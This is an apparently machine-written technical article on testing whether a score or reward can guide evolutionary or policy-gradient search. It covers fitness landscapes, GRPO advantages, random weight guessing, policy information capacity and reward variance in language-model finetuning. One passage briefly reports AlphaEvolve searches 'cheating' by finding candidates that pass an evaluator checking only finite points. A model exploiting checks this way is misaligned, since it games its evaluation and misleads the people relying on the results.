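# Checking that a score can guide a search before optimizing against it

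## What it means for a score to guide a search

Guided search is a family of methods for problems that have too many possible solutions to list. Each method proposes candidates, uses an evaluation to give each one a number, and bases its next proposals on the candidates with better numbers. A candidate can be a program, a prompt, a language model's answer, or the set of weights that controls a robot. Researchers in evolutionary computation call the number fitness, those in reinforcement learning call it reward, and "score" covers both.

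A score can correctly identify the best candidate and still be useless to a search. Suppose a lock has four dials of ten digits each. If the score is 1 when the lock opens and 0 otherwise, 9,999 of the 10,000 combinations score 0, and a search can do no better than try them one by one. If the score is the number of correct digits, a search can turn one dial at a time, keep any change that raises the score, and open the lock within about forty tries. Both scores rank the same combination highest, but only the second gives the wrong combinations different scores that a search can follow.

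### Two loops that run on a score

The evolutionary loop is easiest to see in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, introduce it by way of plain hill-climbing. Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. A hill-climber starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, keeps the change if the score (edges, minus a penalty for forbidden shapes) goes up, and stops when no change helps. AlphaEvolve does something similar with programs that produce such graphs, or that search for them:

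1. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a number.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs it has so far.
3. A language model writes altered versions of them.
4. The evaluator scores the new versions, the good ones become parents in their turn, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The store of programs is finite. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes that when the store fills up, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some. To the extent that selection depends on rank, only the order of the scores matters, so adding 1,000 to every score would not change the ranking or the search.

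Reinforcement learning of the policy-gradient kind keeps one model and adjusts its weights. The model samples some outputs, the evaluation scores them, and an update makes the better ones likelier. For a model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, moves the weights along

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \right],$$

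where $J$ is the average reward, $y$ is an output and $R(y)$ its reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more probable, and the reward says how hard to push that way. The formula takes the derivative of the model's probabilities and never of $R$, so the reward can come from a test suite or a human judge.

Here too, only differences in reward matter. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own outputs is zero, and any constant added to every reward cancels out. Han and Hu (2026) describe an exception in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Large training systems often sample outputs from a slightly different version of the model and reweight them to compensate. If engineers cap those weights, the constant no longer cancels. Han and Hu propose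 defining the update as a covariance between the reward and the reweighted direction term, which restores the cancellation.

A popular method for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), builds the comparison in. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes for each answer an "advantage", which *F-GRPO* (2026) writes as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon},$$

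with $\bar{R}$ the group's mean reward, $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative one less likely. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 get advantages of about +1, −1, −1, +1. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 1, 1 all get zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

Dividing by $\sigma_R$ magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 also produce advantages of about +1, −1, −1, +1. If the 0.01 difference is measurement noise, it drives as large an update as a real success would. Variants that subtract the mean without dividing avoid this problem.

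The two loops are more similar than they look. Biologists describe selection with the Price equation, in which selection changes a trait's population average in proportion to the covariance between the trait and fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) treats this selection term as the product of the variance in the population and a selection gradient, which is how steeply fitness rises with the trait. If every candidate has the same fitness, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change the average, as with the four equal rewards. This is the sense of "gradient" that matters for checking a score. A usable gradient consists of score differences among the candidates within reach that are large, reliable and well directed enough for the search to follow. The score itself can be a whole number, or a pass or fail.

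### The landscape, and why it depends on the moves

A search guided by a score is usually pictured as a landscape, where candidates are places, candidates one small change apart are neighbors, and the score is height. Biologists usually credit this picture to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who presented it in 1932 at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. The speakers in his session had to avoid mathematics, according to *Adaptive multiscapes*, and a picture let him explain his ideas without it.

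*Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) retraces Wright's argument that a species only ever occupies a tiny part of the field of possible gene combinations, since even cautious guesses about the number of genes give more combinations than there are particles in the universe. Wright drew a small case with 32 combinations, each one step away from five others and two steps away from ten. In a rugged field, Wright wrote, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie beyond valleys that selection will not cross.

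Wright's drawing of a fitness landscape, with contour lines around hills, has two dimensions, but he estimated that a true one would need about 9,000. Pigliucci objects that nobody can arrange genotypes on a page so that the contours mean anything. This matters when checking a score because a candidate that looks like a peak in a drawing may still have room to improve in a direction the drawing leaves out.

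*Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (2026) defines a landscape as a set of candidates, a list of which candidates can be reached from each one in a single step, and a function that gives each candidate a score. A slope is the difference in score between two neighbors, meaning candidates one step apart.

A score has no landscape until someone specifies how the search moves. In *Human search in a fitness landscape*, Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2020) mapped one scoring function on eight-bit strings under different moves. Moves that flip one bit can connect any two strings, but moves that flip exactly two split the landscape into two halves with no path between them, because flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is even or odd. On another function, a climber that flipped single bits tended to get stuck. One that moved whole blocks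 of bits, as human players of the same puzzle had done, had a much smoother landscape to climb, even though the scores were identical.

When a language model makes the changes, the moves available to the search are the changes that model tends to make. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) covers six algorithm-design tasks and six language models, and reports that the structure of the landscape varied significantly with both the task and the model. So a check run with one model may not hold for another. In reinforcement learning, the search is limited to what the model being trained is likely to produce. If a correct answer turns up once in a million samples, a run that draws a few thousand will probably never score one.

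### Ways a score can fail to guide

The table below gives invented scores for five candidates, ordered by true quality from A (worst) to E (best). Each candidate is one small change away from the next. A row shows the scores that one evaluation might assign to all five.

| Kind of score | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 10 | 25 | 45 | 60 | 80 |
| Flat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
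| Saturated at the bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated at the top | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy, first run | 52 | 47 | 55 | 44 | 50 |
| Noisy, second run | 46 | 54 | 45 | 53 | 49 |
| Rugged | 45 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Sloping away from the best score | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Rewarding the wrong quality | 80 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 10 |

The scores in the flat and saturated rows both fail to separate the candidates, but for different reasons. A flat score measures something on which these candidates don't differ. A saturated score may measure the right thing with a test that is too hard or too easy for all of them, and it would separate stronger or weaker candidates. In GRPO, saturation produces silent groups, in which the model's sampled answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, so the reward variance (how much reward varies over the model's answers to that prompt) is zero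 in the sample.

A score can also be flat locally. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about arranging cylinders so that each touches all the others. They scored arrangements with a continuous function of distances rather than a count of the cylinders that touch, which most small shifts would leave unchanged. The search went faster and did better with the continuous score.

A connected region of equal scores is a plateau, and *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) calls a candidate on it with a better neighbor a portal. An evolutionary search that accepts ties can wander across a plateau until it reaches a portal, but a group of samples with equal scores contributes nothing to a policy-gradient update. Vuculescu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that ties help search on rugged landscapes and only slow it down on smooth ones.

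Noise is harder to spot because the search does not stall. C scores highest in the first noisy run and B in the second, and all five candidates average between 48.5 and 50.5 over the two runs. A search using such a score still picks winners and appears to make progress, because the maximum of random draws rises with the number of draws even when the candidates are no better.

In the rugged row, the scores are real and the best candidate has the best score. But a search that accepts only improvements stays at A if it starts there, and stops at A or C if it starts at B. Real program search seems to be quite rugged too. The study of six language models found many local peaks of similar height, especially when the task was to design heuristics for combinatorial problems.

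The last two rows both lead a search the wrong way. The first is a deceptive landscape. E has the top score, but everywhere else the scores rise toward A, so only a search that starts next to E is likely to find it. In the final row, a search climbs smoothly to the worst candidate. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this problem and called it "cheating". For example, when a solution had to be positive everywhere, an evaluator might check only a finite set of points, and the search would find candidates that were positive at those points but not everywhere.

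### Four questions, and what it costs to ask them

The failures in the table call for different tests, and it helps to keep four questions apart:

- Do scores differ from candidate to candidate?
- Do they differ by more than the noise in measuring them?
- Do small changes, of the kind the search will make, lead upward?
- Do higher scores mean better candidates?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. If programs are scored by a fixed formula that scrambles their text into a number, the scores differ widely and come out the same every time, but a small change raises the score only by chance. If essays are scored by length, the scores differ and repeat exactly, and adding a word always helps, but the winning essays are only long. It is also common for a score to be accurate but give a search no guidance. A checker that accepts only complete, correct proofs of a hard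 theorem is about as accurate as a score can be, but if every candidate within reach fails, they all score 0.

Checking a score mostly takes evaluations. For example, scoring a pilot sample of 50 candidates four times each takes 200 evaluations and helps estimate both the spread of the scores and their noise. Trying five small changes on each of 20 candidates takes another 100. Checking whether higher scores mean better candidates also requires a judgment of quality that does not come from the score, perhaps from an expert who reviews twenty candidates. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison that puts AlphaEvolve's typical use at thousands of language-model samples and that of its predecessor, FunSearch, at millions. The 300 evaluations in the example are 6 percent of a search that uses 5,000. FunSearch needed evaluations that took no more than twenty minutes on one processor, whereas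 AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many machines. If each evaluation takes one machine-hour, the checks take 300 machine-hours and the search takes 5,000.

For a cheap search the sums come out differently. On one inequality that Georgiev and colleagues used as a test bed, beating the published bound took a few dollars of language-model calls, and nobody needs a pilot study to decide whether to spend that. (The winner still needs checking, since a few dollars will also buy a loophole.)

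The larger saving may be in people's time. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took them up to a few hours, but their problems mostly came with a number to optimize. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes significant effort over many months to find the constraints and reward landscapes that guided the system to valid solutions. Much of that effort surely went into learning what they wanted, which they could not have learned from a pilot sample. But a full run can fail because of the score, the moves or the problem itself, and the failure alone does not show which. A few hundred evaluations beforehand can at least rule out a score that is flat or mostly noise where the search begins.

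## Measuring how widely scores spread before any search

The easiest check is to score a pilot sample, a small set of candidates that the search might itself propose, and see how much the scores differ. This requires no reference solutions or judgment of quality.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from whatever will produce the search's first candidates. If the search will train a neural network from scratch, that means drawing weights from its initialization distribution. If a language model will write programs from a task description, it means using the same model, prompt and temperature (which controls how random the output is). If the search will edit a starting program, the sample should be edits to that program, because programs written from scratch will probably vary much more.

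Hand-picked examples can badly overstate the spread, because people pick examples they already know to differ, while a search has to find the difference by itself. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag at the top. Each time step subtracts one point and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so a failure scores −200. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a hand-written rule based on the car's velocity scores −119.5, about 80 points better than a car that never moves. But PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, never reached the flag in the same experiments, so it scored −200 at every checkpoint and had no difference in score to follow.

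*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) describes a program search whose first generation makes a good pilot sample. For each task, a language model began each of ten searches by writing 50 control programs from scratch, before it had seen any scores. The table compares these programs with a policy that acts at random.

| Task | Random actions | Median program | Best of 50 (median over ten searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
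| CartPole | 21.9 | 21.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar | −200.0 | −200.0 | −120.3 |
| Acrobot | −500.0 | −500.0 | −82.0 |
| LunarLander | −200.8 | −423.9 | −32.8 |
| BipedalWalker | −101.0 | −106.4 | −39.6 |
| CarRacing | −32.7 | −60.0 | 226.1 |

On all six tasks, the median program did no better than random actions, but the best of 50 did far better. The median alone would have made these scores look useless. Luck explains part of the best program's lead, but the winners kept most of it when Farmer ran them on 100 new episodes. The sample also shows that scores saturate on CartPole, where a program has to balance a pole on a moving cart. All ten searches reached the maximum of 500 there in their first generation.

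A pilot needs a rule for handling candidates that crash before it begins. Suppose 25 of 50 programs crash and score 0, and the other 25 all score 60. The standard deviation is 30, which looks large enough to guide a search, but the score only separates programs that run from programs that don't. Plotting the valid candidates separately would show this. It also helps to treat crashes in the pilot exactly as the search will treat them.

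### Random weight guessing

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, turned this kind of sampling into a fixed procedure. Random weight guessing means filling a neural network with random weights and running it on the task with no training at all. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio had used it in 2001 to show that some benchmarks were trivial. Oller and colleagues used it to describe five classic control tasks:

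1. Choose a small network. They tried one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers.
2. Draw 10,000 sets of weights from a standard normal distribution.
3. Run each network for 20 episodes, meaning complete attempts at the task from varying starting conditions, and record the total reward of each.
4. Compute the mean and variance of each network's 20 scores, and sort the networks by mean.

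Across five tasks and three architectures, this comes to 3 million episodes, which took under 20 hours on one 32-core machine. Three plots then show the results for each case.

The first is a histogram of the mean scores, with counts on a logarithmic scale so that rare high scores stay visible. On CartPole, which in this version has a maximum score of 200, the counts fall steadily as the score rises from 10 to 190 and then jump in the top bin. Over 3 percent of the networks averaged above 195, the threshold for solving the task. If a fraction $p$ of candidates succeeds, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$, and finding the first success takes $1/p$ candidates on average. At 3 percent, that average is about 33 networks, and the chance of finding a success within 100 is 95 percent. Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole was too easy to be a useful test of sophisticated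 algorithms.

The second plot ranks the networks' scores from worst to best. A steady slope means that intermediate scores exist. A jump suggests that the good networks do something qualitatively different, and a flat stretch means that many networks have the same score. Four of the five tasks had smooth slopes above some fairly low rank. MountainCar had a long flat stretch at −200, and Oller and colleagues advised using methods that explore well there.

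Two networks with neighboring ranks can have completely different weights, so a smooth curve doesn't show whether a search can get from one to the other. The researchers went too far in also taking the curve's smoothness as a sign that learning could proceed step by step with little risk of getting stuck.

The third plot shows the variance of each network's scores against their mean. The CartPole points form an arch because the worst networks always fail and the best always succeed, while those in the middle succeed from some starting positions and fail from others. The scores are therefore noisiest in the middle range, where learning would take place. Variance components analysis, a statistical method that splits variation by source, can be used to compare this noise with the real differences between networks.

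Oller and colleagues ran everything with and without bias terms, constants added to the inputs of each neuron. This side experiment may be the most useful result for anyone designing a search. The next table gives the 99.9th percentile of the mean scores for networks with two hidden layers, which about ten networks in 10,000 reach.

| Task | Solved at | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|---|
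| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −81.4 | −81.5 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −939.5 | −969.3 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −149.2 | −200.0 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 73.5 | 0.0 |

For the simplest network, the MountainCar figures are −144.2 without bias terms and −200 with them. So with bias terms, at most about ten networks in 10,000 averaged better than −200, which is total failure, and a pilot sample of 50 would contain only −200s at least 95 percent of the time. The two cases used the same task and reward and differed only in how the candidates were represented. A flat pilot sample therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the score is the problem, and trying another representation may take less work than designing another score.

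### Policy information capacity

Plots are hard to compare across dozens of tasks. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, proposed a single number to replace them, based on entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is: $H(R) = -\sum_r p(r)\log p(r)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes if the logarithm has base 2. Policy information capacity (PIC) is

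$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\right],$$

where $R$ is the return, meaning the total reward of an episode, and $\Theta$ is a randomly drawn set of weights. The first term is the unpredictability of returns when nobody knows which candidate produced them. The second is the unpredictability that remains, on average, once the candidate is known. The difference is how much knowing the candidate helps to predict the return.

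If four equally likely candidates always return 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the pooled returns have an entropy of 2 bits, each candidate's own returns have zero entropy, and PIC is 2 bits. If all four instead return 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, the pooled entropy and each candidate's own entropy are both 1 bit, so PIC is 0. The returns in the second case vary, but choosing a different candidate does not affect them.

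To estimate PIC, Furuta and colleagues draw $N$ sets of weights, run each for $M$ episodes, and divide the range between the lowest and highest return into equal bins. They compute the entropy of all $NM$ returns together, then subtract the average entropy of a single set's $M$ returns.

This estimate takes many episodes per candidate. Suppose each of the four coin-flipping candidates runs only once, and two of them get 1. The pooled entropy is 1 bit and each candidate's single result has zero entropy, so the estimate is 1 bit instead of the true value of 0. The entropy measured from $M$ episodes can't exceed $\log M$, which it reaches when every episode lands in its own bin. The main experiments used 1,000 episodes per candidate and 100,000 bins, so the ceiling in natural logarithms was 6.91. The average entropy per candidate for Pendulum was 6.81, so nearly every episode must have had its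 own bin, and the PIC of 3.71 for that task is probably too high.

Furuta and colleagues back PIC with a bound on how often a search will put two policies in the wrong order. If returns are normally distributed with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, and the search averages $n$ episodes of each policy, then

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}\right)^2\right).$$

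For two policies whose means differ by 10 and whose standard deviations are both 10, the bound is 54 percent with 5 episodes each and 8 percent with 20. The entropy of a normal distribution is $\log(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e})$, so the same bound can use entropies in place of standard deviations. Averaging it over random pairs of policies gives the published version:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-\pi e\, n\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{e^{H_1}+e^{H_2}}\right)^2\right)\right].$$

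A high PIC requires varied returns overall and consistent returns from each policy, and both tend to make this bound small.

But PIC doesn't depend on which returns are good, so it stays the same if every return changes sign and the best policy becomes the worst. A variant, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), addresses this by converting each return $r$ into a probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\eta)$ that the episode was "optimal", where $r_{\max}$ is the maximum return and $\eta$ is a temperature. Returns far below the maximum get a probability near zero and hardly affect the result. POIC is then $H(O) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(O \mid \Theta=\theta)]$, where $O$ is 1 for an optimal episode and 0 otherwise, and Furuta and colleagues choose $\eta$ to maximize it.

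The test compared both measures with the solvability of 13 tasks, meaning how well a range of reinforcement learning algorithms did on each task on average. The variant, POIC, passed, with a correlation of 0.81, or 0.78 without the three tasks on which it was highest. PIC, which has the theoretical argument behind it, failed. Its correlation was −0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 tasks, while the plain variance of returns correlated at 0.37. PIC was highest for MountainCarContinuous, where the algorithms did rather poorly, and much lower for CartPole, which nearly all of them solved.

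Both did better at comparing rewards within a single task, which is closer to what someone checking a score wants to know. Furuta and colleagues tried 16 reward functions on each of two tasks that involve reaching a goal, computed PIC and POIC without training, and then trained PPO on each reward. Both measures correlated positively with the training results. In one family of rewards for the Reacher task, a robot arm lost a point for every step it spent farther than some threshold from the target:

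| Threshold | PIC | POIC | PPO's normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.00001 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.297 | 0.0013 | 0.111 |
| 0.10 | 0.541 | 0.0103 | 0.376 |
| 0.15 | 0.561 | 0.0329 | 0.586 |

Random policies were enough to predict that PPO would learn almost nothing with the tightest threshold. However, the normalized score measures success on the shaped reward, and an arm that stops within 0.15 of the target has not necessarily learned to touch it. The results for the other task, Pointmaze, are less trustworthy because the published PIC values for its four threshold rewards match the training scores to every printed digit, which looks like a copying error.

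Choosing network architectures this way worked much less well. On the Walker2d walking task, the correlation between PIC and PPO's results across architectures was 0.78 with one weight initialization and −0.97 with another.

### Tests on tasks of known difficulty

The 13 tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to know how they should be ranked. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) built a cleaner test from robot arms that reach for a target. They used a short arm with one joint, a longer arm with one joint, and a two-joint arm as long as the longer one. Each had a dense reward, which improves as the arm gets closer, and a sparse one, which changes only at the target. Control theory implies that two joints are harder than one. Training runs confirmed this and showed that sparse rewards were harder than dense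 ones. With the sparse reward, the standard algorithm they used could not solve the two-joint task without an added technique.

They then ran 10,000 random policies for 500 episodes each. With dense rewards, PIC was highest for the two-joint arm (4.20, against 4.15 and 4.01), wrongly ranking the hardest task as the easiest. POIC got that comparison right, but for the two-joint arm it was higher with the sparse reward than with the dense one. Someone using POIC to choose between those rewards would have picked the sparse one, on which plain training failed.

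The older plots did better than PIC and POIC. The scores of random policies on the two-joint arm had a narrower histogram and a flatter sorted curve, which was almost level with the sparse reward. But the plots couldn't distinguish between the two one-joint arms. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that PIC and POIC go wrong because random weights rarely land in the good regions, and because the sampled area stays fixed while a learning algorithm moves. The ceiling on estimated entropy, only 6.2 for 500 episodes, may also contribute. For a pilot sample of a few hundred evaluations, the plots are the better choice.

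*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) also starts from random behavior, but compares actions instead of whole policies. It scores each available action by the average return when the agent takes that action and then acts at random. Deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the highest-scoring action is also optimal, and tends to fail otherwise. The "effective horizon" is roughly how many steps of lookahead are needed before random play identifies the right action. Bounds based on it tracked the performance of two standard algorithms more closely than earlier theoretical bounds did, and it could predict the effects of reward shaping. Checking whether the actions agree requires knowing the optimal policy, so this method is harder to use on a new problem than a histogram.

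### Sampling around language models

Random guessing seems hopeless for a network with billions of weights, and from scratch it is. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that it works surprisingly well around a pretrained language model. They add small random changes $\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$ and measure the solution density,

$$\delta(m) = P_\epsilon\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\right],$$

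the probability that a random change raises the score $s$ by at least $m$. This is a good quantity to estimate from any pilot sample, because it counts only candidates that beat the starting point. In a family of models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose with size. Choosing the best random variants and letting them vote did nothing for a very small model, and accuracy stayed near zero for models without pretraining.

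It is less clear why the good variants score well. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola traced 19.0 percentage points of correct answers to corrected formatting, where the original model had solved the problem but written the answer in a form the checker rejected. Only 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added random, fixed preferences for some output tokens over others. With the same selection and voting, this raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for random changes to the weights. So a gain from selecting among random variants doesn't show that nearby weights give better models, and a search through those weights may find less improvement than the spread suggests.

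The proposer matters as much for small networks. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, the language model Claude wrote the weights of a MountainCar network directly, and the best of its three attempts scored −103.7, compared with −120.2 for the best of the 10,000 random networks with no hidden layer and no bias terms. A pilot sample of random weights would be a poor guide to a search in which Claude proposes the weights.

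Developers of language-model agents now routinely sample before training, though they measure the spread of rewards over one model's attempts at a task. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes running a coding agent four times on each task and keeping the 2,699 tasks that it solved one to three times. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate desktop and web interfaces, where attempts are expensive. *Priced, not passed* (2026) reports a probe of an accounting agent in which all four attempts at each test case had identical losses, so reinforcement learning had no differences between attempts to learn from.

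### What a sample at the start misses

A small pilot sample with no spread in scores doesn't show that a larger search would find nothing. If 50 candidates all score at the floor, the result rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 6 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, a sample of 50 will contain no successes about three times in five, while 5,000 draws from the same source would contain about 50.

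Some regions exist but are too rare for even much larger samples to find. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a search that tried 300 random weight changes at each of several sizes. The search kept the 20 changes that scored highest for a given behavior and retested them on new examples, which removes most of those that scored well by luck. Among behaviors that only a narrow region of weights produces, it found no lasting improvement for the quarter with the narrowest regions, compared with 17 percent of cases for the quarter with the widest.

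Sampling before a search also misses signal that appears only after some progress. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a search for programs that solve visual puzzles. Scores on some tasks stayed flat for several generations and then jumped, and four correct programs appeared only after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations. In Farmer's CarRacing searches, programs written from scratch had a median score of −66 even in later generations, when the model could see summaries of the best programs so far. Programs that combined earlier ones had a median of 391. A sample of programs written from scratch, however large, would not have shown how well combining them worked.

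*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares repeated prompting with evolution on programs that manage a mobile network. With 64 proposals per run, repeated prompting gained little after the first few draws, while evolution kept improving. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. The best score among a model's 12 initial samples correlated strongly with its final score, but models with nearly identical starting scores ended far apart. How often a run improved on its own best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the initial score did, though this is partly built into the measure, since a run that keeps improving tends to finish high.

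One remedy is to sample again later. Furuta and colleagues recomputed PIC and POIC while an evolutionary method trained networks, and both rose during learning and fell gradually once performance leveled off. Nkhumise and colleagues propose drawing new random weights around the current policy after every few updates, but have not tested this. A program search can similarly pause after a few generations to score 50 edits of the current best program. If scores barely varied in the first sample but do vary in this one, the score can guide the search from there, and the remaining problem is to find a better starting point.

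## Measuring reward variation before training a language model

In policy-gradient training, a model learns by comparing its own answers to the same prompt, so those are the scores that have to differ. Reward variance measures how much they do. For a prompt $x$, a model $\pi_\theta$ and a reward $r$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right],$$

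where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the model's average reward on that prompt. This equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independent answers. For a right-or-wrong reward of 1 or 0 and a success probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$.

Only reward differences between answers to the same prompt can guide training. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt gets 0.9 and every answer to a hard prompt gets 0.1. A histogram of all the rewards shows a wide spread, but the variance within each prompt is zero, so the model has no better answer to move toward on either.

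### Why low variance slows learning

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on how hard one prompt can push the model's weights. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta \bar{r}(x)\right\| \le 6L\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ is the most that the model's next-token scores can respond to a small change in the weights, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so a model whose answers all earn 0.1 gets as little push as one whose answers all earn the maximum.

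Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the gradient unchanged, so the gradient equals the average of $(r - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$. The first factor's average absolute value is at most $\sigma$, and the second factor's size is at most $\sqrt{2}L\gamma$, so the gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}L\gamma\,\sigma$. This is tighter than the published limit, because rewards in this range never have a standard deviation above 1. The exponent of 2/3 in the published limit is therefore not important in itself. Under both limits, low variance guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when variance is high.

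To see how often this happens, Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no variance. One was NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its outputs all received similarly low rewards. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on such prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the later change in that reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers.

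Razin and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning was slow only because the model rarely sampled a good answer. They used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time on the examples with low initial variance, while supervised training did so quickly. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each step, did not help because it rescales the update for a whole batch, and low-variance prompts still contribute very little to that update.

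Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for varied outputs did not help either. On NarrativeQA, none of them raised the average training reward above the 0.101 that reinforcement learning reached alone, while a phase of supervised training beforehand raised it to 0.537. Supervised training can do this because it makes a reference answer more likely even if the model would almost never have produced it. A shorter supervised phase, with 1 percent of the labeled prompts and 40 percent of the usual steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after the full phase. The models were GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

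### Accurate reward models with low variance

When human preferences define what is good, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers mostly judge these networks by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. But accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that always gives 0.501 to the better answer and 0.500 to the worse one is perfectly accurate even though its scores have almost no variance.

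Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the earlier result from a single gradient to a whole training run. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of 10. The result also covers the true reward that the reward model stands in for. The hard part of the proof is ruling out that a gradient starts tiny and then grows quickly, and for this they showed that the higher derivatives are small too. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so they tested it in ordinary training:

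1. They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward in place of human judges.
2. They trained five reward models on its preferences. The training sets differed in how many prompts came with answers from Pythia-2.8B, the language model to be trained, and how many came with answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.
3. They made a sixth reward model that ranks answers exactly as the true reward does but separates them much less.
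4. They rescaled all the rewards to a common overall spread and trained Pythia-2.8B on each.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
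| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The rescaling set the variance over all prompts and answers to 1, so a reward variance of 0.630 means that roughly 63 percent of the variation is between answers to the same prompt, which is the variation training can use. For the perfectly accurate model, the figure is about 11 percent.

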